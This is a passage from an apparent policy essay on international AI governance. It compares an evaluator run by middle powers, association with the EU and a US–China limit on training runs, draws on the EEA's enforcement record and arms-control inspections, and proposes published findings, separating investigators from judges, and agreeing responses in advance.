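The middle powers are the most promising new case. The most likely breach is that one government quietly admits an untested model so that its own companies can use it first. Sales are public, so the others would notice within days, and they could wait a year for a court to settle what the rule meant. The evaluator could draft its decisions and leave national regulators to adopt them, as EU agencies and the Authority do in finance. The weakness is that most of the strongest models come from the United States and China,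 so the members would control which models enter their own markets but not what foreign laboratories do. A developer could also withhold a model from all of them until one gave in.

Association with the EU is the closest match, and the least ambitious. It would deal with negligent regulators, as the EEA's institutions already do. But newcomers would probably not get the treatment Norway gets. Fredriksen notes that in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice refused to accept that Britain's trade agreement creates a relationship as special as the EEA's. He also describes how the EU increasingly mixes market rules with industrial policy and security. Its law on semiconductors, for example, is partly about the internal market and partly about relations with other countries, and even after three decades of practice it is hard to say whether such a law belongs in the EEA. AI rules could easily raise the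 same question.

A US–China limit on AI training does worst on the most important criterion, which is how much a party could gain by cheating. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If American developers kept to the limit while a Chinese laboratory secretly trained for 100 days, the laboratory could make up nearly half of that lead. The Americans would be similarly tempted to cheat, since a secret run could turn a small lead into a large one. Baker and colleagues likewise argue that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same.

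The earlier model of delay shows which weakness to fix first. It calculates how large the monthly gain from a breach can be, as a multiple of the later monthly loss, before a state no longer does better by complying. If the middle powers discover 90% of breaches and respond after six months, this limit is about 5.6. For association with the EU, with the same chance of discovery but a response after two years, it is about 2.4. If the United States and China respond after one month but discover only half of breaches, it is just under 1. Raising their chance of discovery to 90% increases the limit to about 8.

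These inputs are invented, but the comparison suggests that two rivals should work on inspection first and treat a court as a much lower priority.

### The case that the EEA is special

All of this assumes that the EEA's experience says something about other places. A sceptic can argue that it says very little.

The three EFTA states in the EEA are small and rich. They can afford good civil servants, and no EEA rule has ever made them choose between compliance and their safety. They have about 6 million people between them and sit beside a market of some 449 million. Their need for access to that market is a simpler explanation for their compliance than the two-pillar arrangement.

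They and the EU also trust each other. In 2020 the Court of Justice described their relationship as resting on "proximity, long-standing common values and European identity", words that Fredriksen quotes. He explains that the common market works only if each country accepts the others' decisions, which requires confidence in their courts. Losing that confidence has ended cooperation. In 2020 the Norwegian Courts Administration withdrew from a joint programme with its Polish counterpart because of the rule of law crisis in Poland. The US and China would start an agreement with less trust than Norway and Poland had left.

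The record of cases also supports the sceptic. The Authority took 149 infringement actions to court between 1994 and June 2025, according to the EFTA Court (2025). Of these, 115 were about rules that a state had failed to put into its law, and only 34, roughly one a year, concerned the substance of what a state had done. The design has therefore been tested often on states that are late in adopting rules, but much less on governments that defend a policy they want to keep. The hardest such dispute is over whether EEA rules must prevail over Icelandic statutes, and Iceland has held out on it for years.

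Finally, the EEA is a single case, and its members selected themselves. Swiss voters rejected it and three other countries soon left for full EU membership, so the remaining members are the ones it suits.

Most of this is right. It probably explains why the EEA EFTA states obey, and it rules out copying the whole arrangement between rivals. Some details point the other way. For instance, the EU also depends on Norway, which in 2023 exported gas equivalent to more than 30% of what the EU consumed. But gas was not needed to make Norway apply rules on posted workers or to keep the EU in the agreement.

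The sceptic would be wrong only to conclude that no part of the EEA's design can be used in an AI agreement. Some parts, such as letting each side inspect only its own companies, depend on trust, but others are useful because trust is missing. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little when they signed the START I nuclear treaty in 1991, yet Scher and colleagues report that inspectors made hundreds of site visits in its first few years.

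### What could travel

**Published findings.** Publishing a finding takes few resources and does not depend on the accused state's goodwill. If great powers obey an AI limit mainly to protect their reputations, as Finke expects, outsiders need to know who broke the rules. In a US–China agreement, inspectors could publish a short conclusion, such as "this site used 20% more computing power than declared", and keep the evidence confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes detailed reports even though its staff may not disclose industrial secrets.

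The inspectors would have to be credible to third countries, since each rival will call an unwelcome finding biased. Mixed teams would help, as would requiring dissenting inspectors to publish their reasons, because an unexplained refusal to sign would then look politically motivated, as it probably would be.

**The agreement should separate investigators from judges.** In the draft, the Council approves the inspection, decides whether there was a violation, recommends the response and reviews any protective action. When the dispute is between the Council's two members, the accuser and the accused share all four roles. In the EEA, the Authority investigates and the court decides, and the court has ruled against the Authority.

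The United States and China are unlikely to accept a foreign court, but they could still separate fact-finding from decisions about how to respond. Inspections could go ahead, and the technical body's findings of fact could stand, unless both countries objected. The Council would decide only what to do about the findings. Under a similar rule, the World Trade Organization adopts a panel's ruling unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it.

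Both countries have already accepted something similar by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspections proceed by default. This is only mildly encouraging. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, so neither country has had to open a site it wanted to keep closed.

**Agreed responses.** Small, rich states can negotiate after a breach because little happens while they talk. Rivals in the middle of a training run cannot wait for such talks, so a list of responses agreed in advance is more valuable to them than to the EEA. The draft's rule that a protective action must state its target and stopping conditions should also apply to milder measures. If China suspended a delivery of minerals over an American violation, for example, both governments would know which inspection report would end the suspension.

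Such a list can work only if the parties have a benefit to withhold, though they need not be wealthy or friendly. Norway, for example, could lose access to the EU's market. The United States and China would have to create a comparable benefit before their first dispute.
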